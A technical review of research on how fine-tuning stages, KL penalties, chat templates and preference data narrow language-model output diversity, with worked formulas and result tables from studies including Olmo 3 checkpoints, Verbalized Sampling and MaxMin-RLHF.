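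The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six value dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. They trained twelve copies of a model, one for each side of each dimension, and tested them on questions not used in training.

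The default score is the share of questions on which the model favours the trained side when the prompt names no side. Steerability is the share on which it follows instructions to take either side. Recognition is the share on which it correctly identifies which answer belongs to which side. The table gives these percentages for Llama 3.1.

| | Default | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
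| Before training | 50 | 88 | 76 |
| After SFT toward one side | 100 | 0.9 | 11 |
| After further training on recognition | 90 | 95 | 94 |

The default starts at 50 because the average includes one copy trained toward each side. After SFT, the models nearly always chose the trained side, even when explicitly told to choose the other. The effect was just as strong on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

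The last row suggests that SFT had not erased the other perspective. Brief training on recognition questions, with no instructions to take a side, restored steerability and left the default mostly in place. But the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When told to argue against their training, the models scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after it, which is still on the requested side of neutral. The multiple-choice figures therefore overstate how much a user would lose in conversation.

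Results were also weaker on survey questions. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward the majority view of very liberal Democrats or of very conservative Republicans. The models' default score rose to 93%, and their steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

### What the penalty did in the steering experiments

Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 with a learned reward and a KL penalty, varying β (they state its reciprocal). The default score was 52% at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and about 90% at β = 0.02. This pattern fits the formula for the log-odds at the optimum, where a reward gap of 0.3, typical of their reward models, multiplies the odds by 4.5 at β = 0.2 and by about 3 million at β = 0.02. If one answer is 20 times as likely as another under the original model but the other has the higher reward, the first answer remains more likely at β = 0.2 but not at β = 0.02. In the experiment,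 the models trained with the largest penalties did tend to favour the same side as the original model.

In other runs, the preference labels were split. When 75% favoured one side, the reward model gave that side the higher score on nearly every question, and at β = 0.001 the default score reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. A 55:45 split still produced a default score of 70%.

DPO on GPT-4.1 mini made the default almost completely one-sided at every β, including β = 2, but steerability depended on β. It stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. The default may have collapsed even under the strong penalty because the preferences were unanimous. With unanimous preferences, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-ratios grows, so no finite gap is optimal at any β.

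In free-form answers, the RLHF models with a fairly strong penalty were less steerable than those with a weak one, scoring 4.3 at β = 0.1 and 5.4 at β = 0.001. This result may not hold for an ordinary KL penalty, because the penalty in these runs compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers and did nothing to stop probability from moving to other text. At β = 0.1, the trained models gave the two answer letters only 13% of the next-token probability, compared with more than 90% for the original model, a shift that an ordinary KL penalty would have penalized heavily.

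These experiments show what one-sided training can do. Dierking and colleagues say the experiments do not describe released models, whose training combines many aims. For released models, they cite *Spectrum Tuning*, in which Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks.

### Sameness between models and against web search

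Even if no model has any per-input diversity, people who use different models may still get different answers. That variety disappears if the models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examines this similarity in answers to open-ended requests.

Models may resemble each other because their developers train on much of the same text or collect similar preferences. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated online commentary, adds that so much ChatGPT output has spread across the internet and into other developers' data that even models without RLHF imitate its habits. If so, a model could have a narrow style that its own alignment training did not cause.

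The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study that compared the variety of claims in 27 language models' answers with that of a simple Google search. The study covered 155 topics, from nuclear weapons and marriage to K-pop, using 200 prompts per topic based on questions from real users. The researchers broke the answers into about 70 million individual claims, or some 17,000 per model and topic.

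All 27 models gave less varied information than the Google search did. GPT-5 was the most varied of them, and the university puts it at least 18.7% below Google. If Google scores 100, GPT-5 scores at most 81.3, so the search is at least 23% more varied than GPT-5.

The study's prompts differ in wording, much as they do in ordinary use when different people ask about the same subject, so it does not strictly measure per-input diversity. Its results suggest that varying the wording produces less variety than a page of search results contains. Dustin Wright, the study's first author, says that people are largely "exposed to the same information over and over again".

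Comparing models with each other or with web search cannot show that alignment reduces variety, because these comparisons leave out the base versions of the same models. A base model might also be less varied than search results, which come from many authors with different purposes. To isolate the effect of alignment, researchers would have to ask a base model and its aligned version the same questions, as West and Potts did with random numbers.

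## Which stage of training removes the diversity

Comparing a base model with its aligned version shows how much diversity was lost, but not which training stage removed it. To identify the stage, researchers need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the end of each one. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, published these checkpoints for three training lines that share one base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of the checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested values.

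### Three lines of training

The Think line produces a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million worked examples, all written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stages are DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and then RLVR. The Instruct line goes through the same three stages but produces a model that answers directly. Its 2.2 million SFT examples contain no reasoning and come from more sources, including several versions of GPT. The third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in their rewards and length of training.

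For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 responses at temperature 0.6, removed any reasoning, and measured the embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93 |

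In the Think line, SFT removed 45–80% of the base model's diversity on every task. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct responses a set contains, averaged about 3.4 for 16 responses from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 from either finished model. Questions about contested values were among the worst affected. On one set of them, both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's diversity.

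The RL-Zero runs changed the model little on most of the tests, which makes their 93% less impressive. On GSM8K, the six versions solved 50 to 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. But one version, trained for longer on code, solved about two thirds of the problems in the programming test HumanEval on the first attempt, while the base model solved fewer than a fifth. Its overall embedding distance on that test was slightly higher than the base model's, but the distance between its working programs was lower, at 0.07 compared with 0.12.

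### The second round of fine-tuning

Judging by the averages, SFT appears to cause most of the diversity loss in both lines, and DPO appears to matter mainly in the Instruct line. However, the Instruct line's −38 for SFT is the net result of two rounds, because that stage starts from the Think model after SFT. The first round removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second raised diversity by 24 points. DPO then removed 23 points.

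The next table follows the Instruct line through all four steps, again as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance.

| | First SFT (Think) | Second SFT (Instruct) | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 30 | 80 | 27 | 26 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 40 | 91 | 28 | 26 |
| Algebra | 37 | 90 | 49 | 39 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35 | 61 | 82 | 45 |
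| Stories | 44 | 51 | 42 | 37 |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

DPO generally removed the most diversity on tasks where the second round of SFT had restored the most, and it removed little on stories and HumanEval, where that round had restored little. GSM8K is an exception, since DPO increased diversity there and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37 points. That drop accounts for more than half of the Instruct line's average loss at the RL stage.

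Some of what DPO removed was probably bad output. On news summarization, a judge model preferred the model's summary to the reference 20% of the time before DPO and 95% after. On algebra problems, however, DPO made correct solutions less varied, cutting the embedding distance between them from 0.110 to 0.067, while accuracy fell from 56% to 51%.

DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity left after SFT in the Think line, and more than a third in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO did little in the Think line because SFT had left it little to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a smaller share of what was left. The preference data differed too, as the Instruct line added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT.

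They attribute the difference between the lines mainly to the SFT data, and they advise developers who value diversity not to train on the output of only one or two teacher models. The rise in diversity during the second round of SFT fits this account, because the method was the same and the data had changed. But the two datasets differ in more than the number of teachers. Only one contains long reasoning, and the starting points also differ. Nobody trained models on datasets that differed only in whether they came from two teachers or many. The study also covers only one model family at one size.

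The evidence is weaker still for the further conclusion that the data determine when a model loses diversity but not how much remains at the end. That conclusion depends on the two lines finishing close together, at 38% and 34%, but they are not independent, because one branches off from the other after the largest loss.

### Errors removed and answers lost

When the researchers compared only correct responses, 83% of the loss of diversity remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. Most of the loss on that test therefore came from correct responses becoming less varied. The same comparison gave 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and under 10% for HumanEval.

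The 38% figure for MBPP is doubtful. The average scores in the paper's appendix imply that real narrowing accounts for 62 to 65% of the loss on MBPP in the finished models, and 38% matches the share due to removed errors in the Instruct model. The programs' structure also suggests real narrowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the structural distance between working MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it hardly changed, but the base model solves so few of those problems that its working programs are a small sample.

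Real narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Much of this difference arises because Think was already 93% accurate on a single attempt. No model in the study solved more than 97% of the problems even once in 16 attempts, so Think could have gained at most about 4 points.

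A fairer comparison uses two models with the same accuracy. On algebra, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% of problems. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from majority voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. There is a similar effect on HumanEval between the two finished models, Think and Instruct. Think solved 88% of problems on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98% and Think 96%.

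The researchers also tested whether the Think format itself makes answers alike, by inserting an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. On most tasks the answers were no more varied, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points. They conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the weights and that no task recovered its diversity, but their scores for summaries contradict the second claim. For summaries of Reddit posts, the embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it rose by more than 80% on both sets of news articles. The summaries also got much worse, so the extra variety may have been of little use.

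### What the Olmo 3 results imply about the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning had no KL penalty in any of the three lines, yet it changed average diversity by only a few points. Leaving the penalty out therefore doesn't always cause a broad collapse. The loss can still be large on tasks close to what the reward measures. The Instruct model's diversity on GSM8K fell 37 points during this stage, while its accuracy rose only from 77 to 80%. The average can hide such losses because it covers 15 tasks, many of them far from what the verifiable rewards measured.

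SFT had no KL penalty either, and it removed the most diversity. It minimises a forward KL, which spreads the model's probability only over what the training text contains. If a problem has two equally good solutions and the data contain only one, the loss on that example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that solution. The loss falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, and it is lowest when the model gives the other solution no probability. If the data contain both solutions equally often, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.5. Training on a narrow set of examples therefore reduces diversity even without a reverse KL.

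DPO is the only stage with a KL penalty, which is implicit in its loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's narrowing to the mode-seeking reverse KL, and they suggest that reinforcement learning without a penalty lets a model rediscover answers that earlier stages suppressed. Neither claim follows from their data, because they had no DPO runs with different values of β and no reinforcement learning runs with a penalty. The preferences could have caused the narrowing at the DPO stage, and the penalty could have limited it.

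The results show that the KL penalty may have little diversity left to preserve. If the Think line's SFT model were the reference, a policy that never moved away from it would have kept only 38% of the base model's diversity.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple model of a choice among several equally good strategies and one bad one. It proves that two common reinforcement learning algorithms eventually settle on a single good strategy without a KL penalty. It also proves that adding the penalty to one of them keeps the good strategies in their initial proportions, as in the tilted distribution. The Olmo 3 runs don't contradict the first result, because it describes training that continues until it converges.

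### Studies that blame SFT

Dang and colleagues also traced the loss to SFT. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 reworded mathematics problems for ten passes. The share of test problems solved in one attempt kept rising, but the share solved at least once in 4 or 32 attempts peaked early and then fell. As training went on, Gemma's 100 samples per GSM8K problem contained fewer different answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic steps, until most of its probability lay on one chain of reasoning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), by four of the same researchers, reports that later reinforcement learning did not restore the lost ability to solve problems when given many attempts.

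They compare this with overconfidence in simple classifiers. When a linear model can separate its training examples perfectly, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. A language model that sees the same few solutions many times may become overconfident in a similar way.

The amount of data and how often it is repeated seem to matter. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for five passes over 114,000 varied problems in mathematics, science and coding. Its answers became less diverse, but the share of competition problems it solved in 16 or 32 attempts kept rising, though more slowly. Similarly, Olmo 3's Think model lost 64% of its diversity on GSM8K during SFT on millions of examples, but it could still solve about as many problems in 16 attempts as the base model.

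SFT can also be a remedy if the data is better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures diversity by the collision probability, which is the chance that two samples match, and subtracts the value for the population the model should imitate from the model's own value. If people choose among three colours with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two people's choices match 38% of the time. A model whose samples match 50% of the time has a gap of 0.12 and is too narrow. A model with a negative gap is too varied. Fine-tuning on more data from the target population improved the match for all four models tested, at least among responses that a program could parse. This result is consistent with the idea that unrepresentative or scarce data, rather than SFT itself, causes narrowing.

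### Studies that blame DPO

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Mind the Gap*, which studies stories. All five instruction-tuned models they tested wrote less varied stories than their base versions. The models continued the first 20 tokens of stories written by people, with 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. These openings kept the base models on task but also added some variety of their own.

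They also measured each stage for two earlier Olmo models, OLMo 7B 0724 and OLMo 2 7B. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, and RLVR had little effect. DPO lowered recall, a measure of how many of the human stories resemble something the model wrote, much more than SFT did. They conclude that training on human preferences is especially harmful to diversity.

The choice of task doesn't explain the disagreement with the Olmo 3 study, because that study included stories from the same forum. On those stories, Think lost 56% of its diversity at SFT and 6% at DPO, and Instruct lost 49% and 9%. Different SFT data are a likely explanation, since a model that has already lost diversity at SFT has less to lose at DPO. Differences in measurement may also contribute. Recall depends on a set of human stories, whereas embedding distance compares the model's responses only with each other. The two studies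 also used different temperatures. Nobody has applied both sets of measurements to both generations of Olmo, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models rather than the measurements.

O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models under controlled conditions for *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, and later papers draw opposite conclusions from their work. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as evidence that the reward-based step reduces diversity, while *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that SFT alone does. Both readings are possible because the effect of each step depends on whether one measures single tokens or whole responses.

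### The chat template

Yun and colleagues studied the chat template, rather than a training stage, as a cause of lost diversity. Chat models normally receive requests in a template that marks the user's turn and the model's turn. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full template and as plain text, without changing the weights. Plain text gave more varied responses in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the embedding distance between completions of a short story rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 with plain text. When they asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the responses were mostly science stories with the template, but also included sport, health and politics with plain text.

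Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and even with the plain words "user" and "assistant", diversity stayed well below that of a bare request. The effect also appeared in a Tulu 3 model whose only post-training was SFT, so it doesn't depend on DPO or reinforcement learning. The researchers think that a model learns during fine-tuning to associate the template with a narrow way of answering. With the template, the first few tokens of the response have lower entropy, so the direction of the response is set early.

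The chat template can distort comparisons between training stages, because aligned models normally receive prompts in a template while base models receive plain text. Peeperkorn and colleagues controlled for this by also giving the instruction-tuned models plain text. These models wrote more varied stories without the template, but their stories were still less varied than the base models', so the template accounts for only part of the loss of diversity.

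These results also qualify the claim that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and that users can't undo it at inference. Karouzos and colleagues tested that claim by removing the reasoning, but they kept the chat template. The same weights can evidently produce more varied text when the prompt looks less like a chat, though the diversity scores don't measure whether the extra responses are good. In separate tests, Yun and colleagues found that performance on GSM8K and IFEval depended on using the same format in training and at inference.

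## How preference data favours familiar and majority answers

When β is small, even slight differences in reward can concentrate the tilted distribution on higher-reward answers. Annotators may prefer text that sounds familiar, and when they disagree, the reward model gives the majority's choice the higher score.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to prefer familiar text apart from its quality. They draw on psychology experiments in which people came to like things they had seen often, and judged statements that were easy to process as truer and better. They model the annotators' reward as

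r(y) = q(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

Here q is true quality and α is the strength of the bias. This is the earlier reward with a preference for likely text, with α in place of λ, so the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

Typicality acts as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most for requests with many equally good answers.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each response's average log-likelihood per token under a large base model. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which response was rated more helpful from the difference in log-likelihood. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error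 of 0.07. As the difference in log-likelihood goes from one standard deviation below zero to one above, a response's chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 percentage points, from about 41% to 59%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, counting how often the preferred response was the more likely one. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The lowest rates were on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, where human annotators chose the preferred response. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, a rate of 51.6% is too close to 50% to rule out chance. GPT-4 made the choices in another dataset, so the higher rate there cannot be direct evidence of human psychology.

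### Familiarity or quality

The rates in the four other datasets don't control for quality. HelpSteer controls for correctness, but two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, relevance or grammar. A garbled sentence is both unlikely under a base model and less helpful, so likelihood may partly reflect differences in quality that the correctness rating doesn't measure.

Annotators' preference for likely text reduces diversity among equally good answers only if they prefer the more familiar ones. If they favour likely text only because garbled text is unlikely, the reward lowers the probability of garbled answers and leaves the odds between two equally good jokes unchanged. West and Potts's poetry contests offer some independent support for a preference for familiarity, since readers' preferences there had almost no correlation with originality, but a lack of reward for originality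 is weaker evidence than a penalty for it would be.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token but used it in a formula for the log-likelihood of the whole response. For a 200-token response, the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0029 in the formula. With this converted α, the exponent is 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 3.9 at β = 0.001. The unconverted α would make it 6.7 at β = 0.1.

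An exponent of 1.03 can still matter for long text. The published figures imply that the average log-likelihoods of two HelpSteer responses typically differ by about 0.6 nats per token. At β = 0.1, the corresponding reward gap of 0.34 multiplies the odds of the more familiar response by about 30. It is unknown whether two equally good plots or arguments differ as much in likelihood, so the bias could be a major or minor cause of collapse.

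If the HelpSteer estimate carried over to one-token answers, the exponent of 6.7 would apply without conversion, and base-model odds of 8:1 would become about a million to one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a uniform choice, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some targets, the leading option's logit was over 14 nats ahead, which is equivalent to odds of more than a million to one. However, the paper links this to instruction-following post-training, which includes more than preference data.

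The formula also treats the base model as the reference, while the usual reference in RLHF is the SFT model. If annotators favour text that is likely under the base model, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

The bias then favours answers typical of the base model, which may not be the ones that SFT made common. If they differ, the bias would make the SFT model's distribution more even.

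Preference data cannot explain diversity lost before a model is trained on preferences. When Zhang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models for poems, embedding distance was 45% for the base model, 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss had occurred by the end of SFT. They did not run a direct test of typicality bias, which would compare a model trained on ordinary preferences with one trained on preferences with the effect of likelihood removed.

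### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any prompt. By this reasoning, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution gives its most likely list, which can contain varied jokes even if the model would write the same list every time.

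They prove that such a list can reproduce the base model's distribution if the model states the right probabilities. To test whether a model does so, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states. Averaged over ten trials, its stated probabilities were within 0.12 nats of the frequencies of state names in a large collection of web text. Direct requests for a state mostly produced California and Texas.

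*Verbalized Sampling*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that its method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting in creative writing. The table shows the average embedding distance among 30 responses, as a percentage, and human judges' ratings of pairs of responses, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The middle column is for prompts that asked for five responses without probabilities.

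| | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list achieves 59 to 89% of the gain when diversity is measured by embedding distance. The full method has a larger advantage in human ratings, because judges found that a plain list barely increased the variety of stories. Asking for probabilities evidently adds something, but the theory doesn't explain what. It predicts an advantage when a program draws from the list according to the stated probabilities, but these tests counted every listed response once.

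The distance scores also don't show whether different users would get different jokes. The 30 responses came from six requests for five jokes each. If every request returned the same five unrelated jokes, only 75 of the 435 pairs of responses would be identical, and the average distance would still be 83% of the maximum.

On 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, 100 direct responses covered 10% of the valid answers. Plain lists covered 64% and Verbalized Sampling 67%, while the share of correct responses fell from 100% to 96% for both. Zhang and colleagues also had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the problems and a stronger model's solutions. The smaller models' average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 32.8% to 30.6% with directly prompted problems, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1%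 with Verbalized Sampling.

In simulated conversations about donating to charity, the method brought the amounts models agreed to give closer to those of real participants. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on human conversations, although its language remained more complex than people's.

Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones, and the quality of the smaller models' writing sometimes fell. Each request also takes longer and uses more tokens. For the Tulu 3 model after DPO, the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity on poems, compared with 24% for direct prompting. Researchers dispute how far prompting can restore what training removed. Asking for a list would help regardless of why the single answers had collapsed, so the method's success is not evidence for typicality bias in particular.

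### From a 60:40 preference to 98:2

Annotators also narrow the optimum when they simply disagree. Suppose a prompt asks for a drink, and 60% of annotators prefer "coffee" to "tea". The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or 0.405. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the odds of coffee at the optimum are

exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

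At β = 1 the model suggests coffee 60% of the time, just as the annotators would. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model suggests coffee 98% of the time. At β = 0.01 it would almost never suggest tea. The reward model matches the annotators' preferences exactly, so better data would not help. Dierking and colleagues saw this kind of amplification when they trained models on split labels.

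Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat the amplification at small β and the influence of the reference model as separate biases. If the reference model outputs tea 90% of the time and coffee otherwise, then at β = 1 the trained model outputs coffee only 14% of the time (odds of 1.5/9), although 60% of annotators prefer it. Lowering β to 0.156 would restore the 60:40 split for this prompt. But if the reference model already outputs coffee 70% of the time, no positive β can lower that to 60%, because the reward is also higher for coffee.

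Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the reference model gives one of two responses almost all the probability, so that the annotators' preferences hardly matter. They drew pairs of responses from fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that such lopsided probabilities were common, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suggest length may be responsible, since every extra token lowers a response's probability.

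However, that measurement compares exact strings, and a model can express the same opinion in many ways. A text that argues for tea and one that argues for coffee can differ in probability by a factor of a billion even if the model recommends the two drinks equally often. The extreme ratios therefore don't show that the reference model had dropped minority opinions.

### Matching the annotators' preferences

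Xiao and colleagues propose a target that reproduces the annotators' preferences:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

They call this preference matching, and they ask which regulariser R(π), added to the reward, has this policy as its optimum. At the optimum, a small increase in any answer's probability must have the same effect on the objective, so r + R(π) + π·R′(π) is the same for every answer. Under the matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

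R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C_1 + C_2/π

The constants don't affect the optimum, because the average of C_2/π over the policy's responses is C_2 times the number of possible responses. The regulariser is therefore the policy's entropy with a weight of 1. Standard RLHF has the same optimum only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same general family doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

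Without a reference model, nothing keeps the text fluent. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Even if the reward for nonsense is lower by 20, which divides each string's probability by about 500 million, the nonsense strings together are still far more probable than the sensible ones. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B without a reference model, its output was unreadable. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF.

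They therefore use the entropy term only for responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. They tested this version by measuring how far each model's preferences diverged from the reward model's over pairs of responses. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57. At β = 0.1 it fell less, from 1.53 to 1.33. The best result for OPT-1.3B was a fall from 1.16 to 0.68.

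Matching preferences more closely did not clearly make the output more varied. In the Llama run at β = 1, the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may confine the model to fewer responses. But an entropy near 1 is implausibly low for whole responses of more than 100 tokens, so the figures are probably averages per token. The responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, so their total entropy may have risen. Sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing their meanings would show whether the output became more varied.

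### One reward for groups that disagree

A single reward model fits a 60:40 split the same way whether every annotator is nearly indifferent or two groups hold firm and opposite views. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) shows that fitting one reward to mixed groups recovers the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who choose answer A over B 90% of the time, and 20% from people who choose B 90% of the time. A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher for everyone. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy produces A about 35,000 times as often as B. A policy that matched the preference rates would keep the 74:26 split, but it would still sometimes give each group the answer it usually rejects.

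Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much worse a group does with a model trained on a shared reward than with one trained on the group's own reward. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, but it depends on the reward model having no information about whose preferences apply. A reward model's input includes the prompt, so it can score answers differently for users who state their tastes there.

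In one experiment, researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes, and varied the groups' proportions. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy on the second group's choices fell to 49%, no better than guessing. When it was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42%.

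Their alternative sorts annotators into groups by their choices, learns a separate reward for each group, and trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. In a test with two groups, this policy beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. A policy trained on a single reward, learned from data with ten majority examples for every minority example, achieved 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

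This approach aims for fairness and produces variety only where no single answer suits everyone. In an experiment with film reviews, one group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a short positive review satisfied both. If each group accepts only its own answer and there is no KL penalty, the policy has to give the two answers equally often, even if one group makes up 1% of the population. Some developers would think this gives a small group too much weight.

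### When the majority answer is wanted

A developer may reasonably want a model to give the majority's answer. If 60% of users prefer one explanation of a grammar rule and 40% prefer another, a model that always gives the first satisfies 60% of users. A model that gives each explanation as often as users prefer it satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. Amplifying the majority is therefore the better policy when users receive a single answer and have not stated a preference.

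Annotators may also disagree because some of them are wrong. If 10% choose a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matches the annotators' distribution of answers will be wrong 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and call for matching only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion or taste.

Matching has a clearer advantage when someone uses the model's answers to learn how opinion is divided. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. Its decision may depend on whether customers are split 90:10 or 20:80, and it cannot learn the size of the minority from a model that always names the more popular dish.

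## Ways to keep diversity during and after training

### Weighting entropy separately

Xiao and colleagues matched annotators' preferences by giving entropy a weight of 1, but without a reference model the text became unreadable. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference model and give entropy a weight of its own. The usual penalty is β times the cross-entropy, −E[log π_ref(y)], minus β times the entropy, so a developer who lowers β to let the policy earn more reward also weakens the incentive for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the cross-entropy the weight λ and the entropy the weight τ, so the quantity to maximise is

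Σ π(y)·r(y) + λ·Σ π(y)·log π_ref(y) − τ·Σ π(y)·log π(y)

Taking −τ out of all three sums gives

−τ·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(λ/τ)·exp(r(y)/τ))]

This has the same form as the expression that led to the tilted distribution, so the same argument gives the optimum:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/τ)·exp(r(y)/τ)

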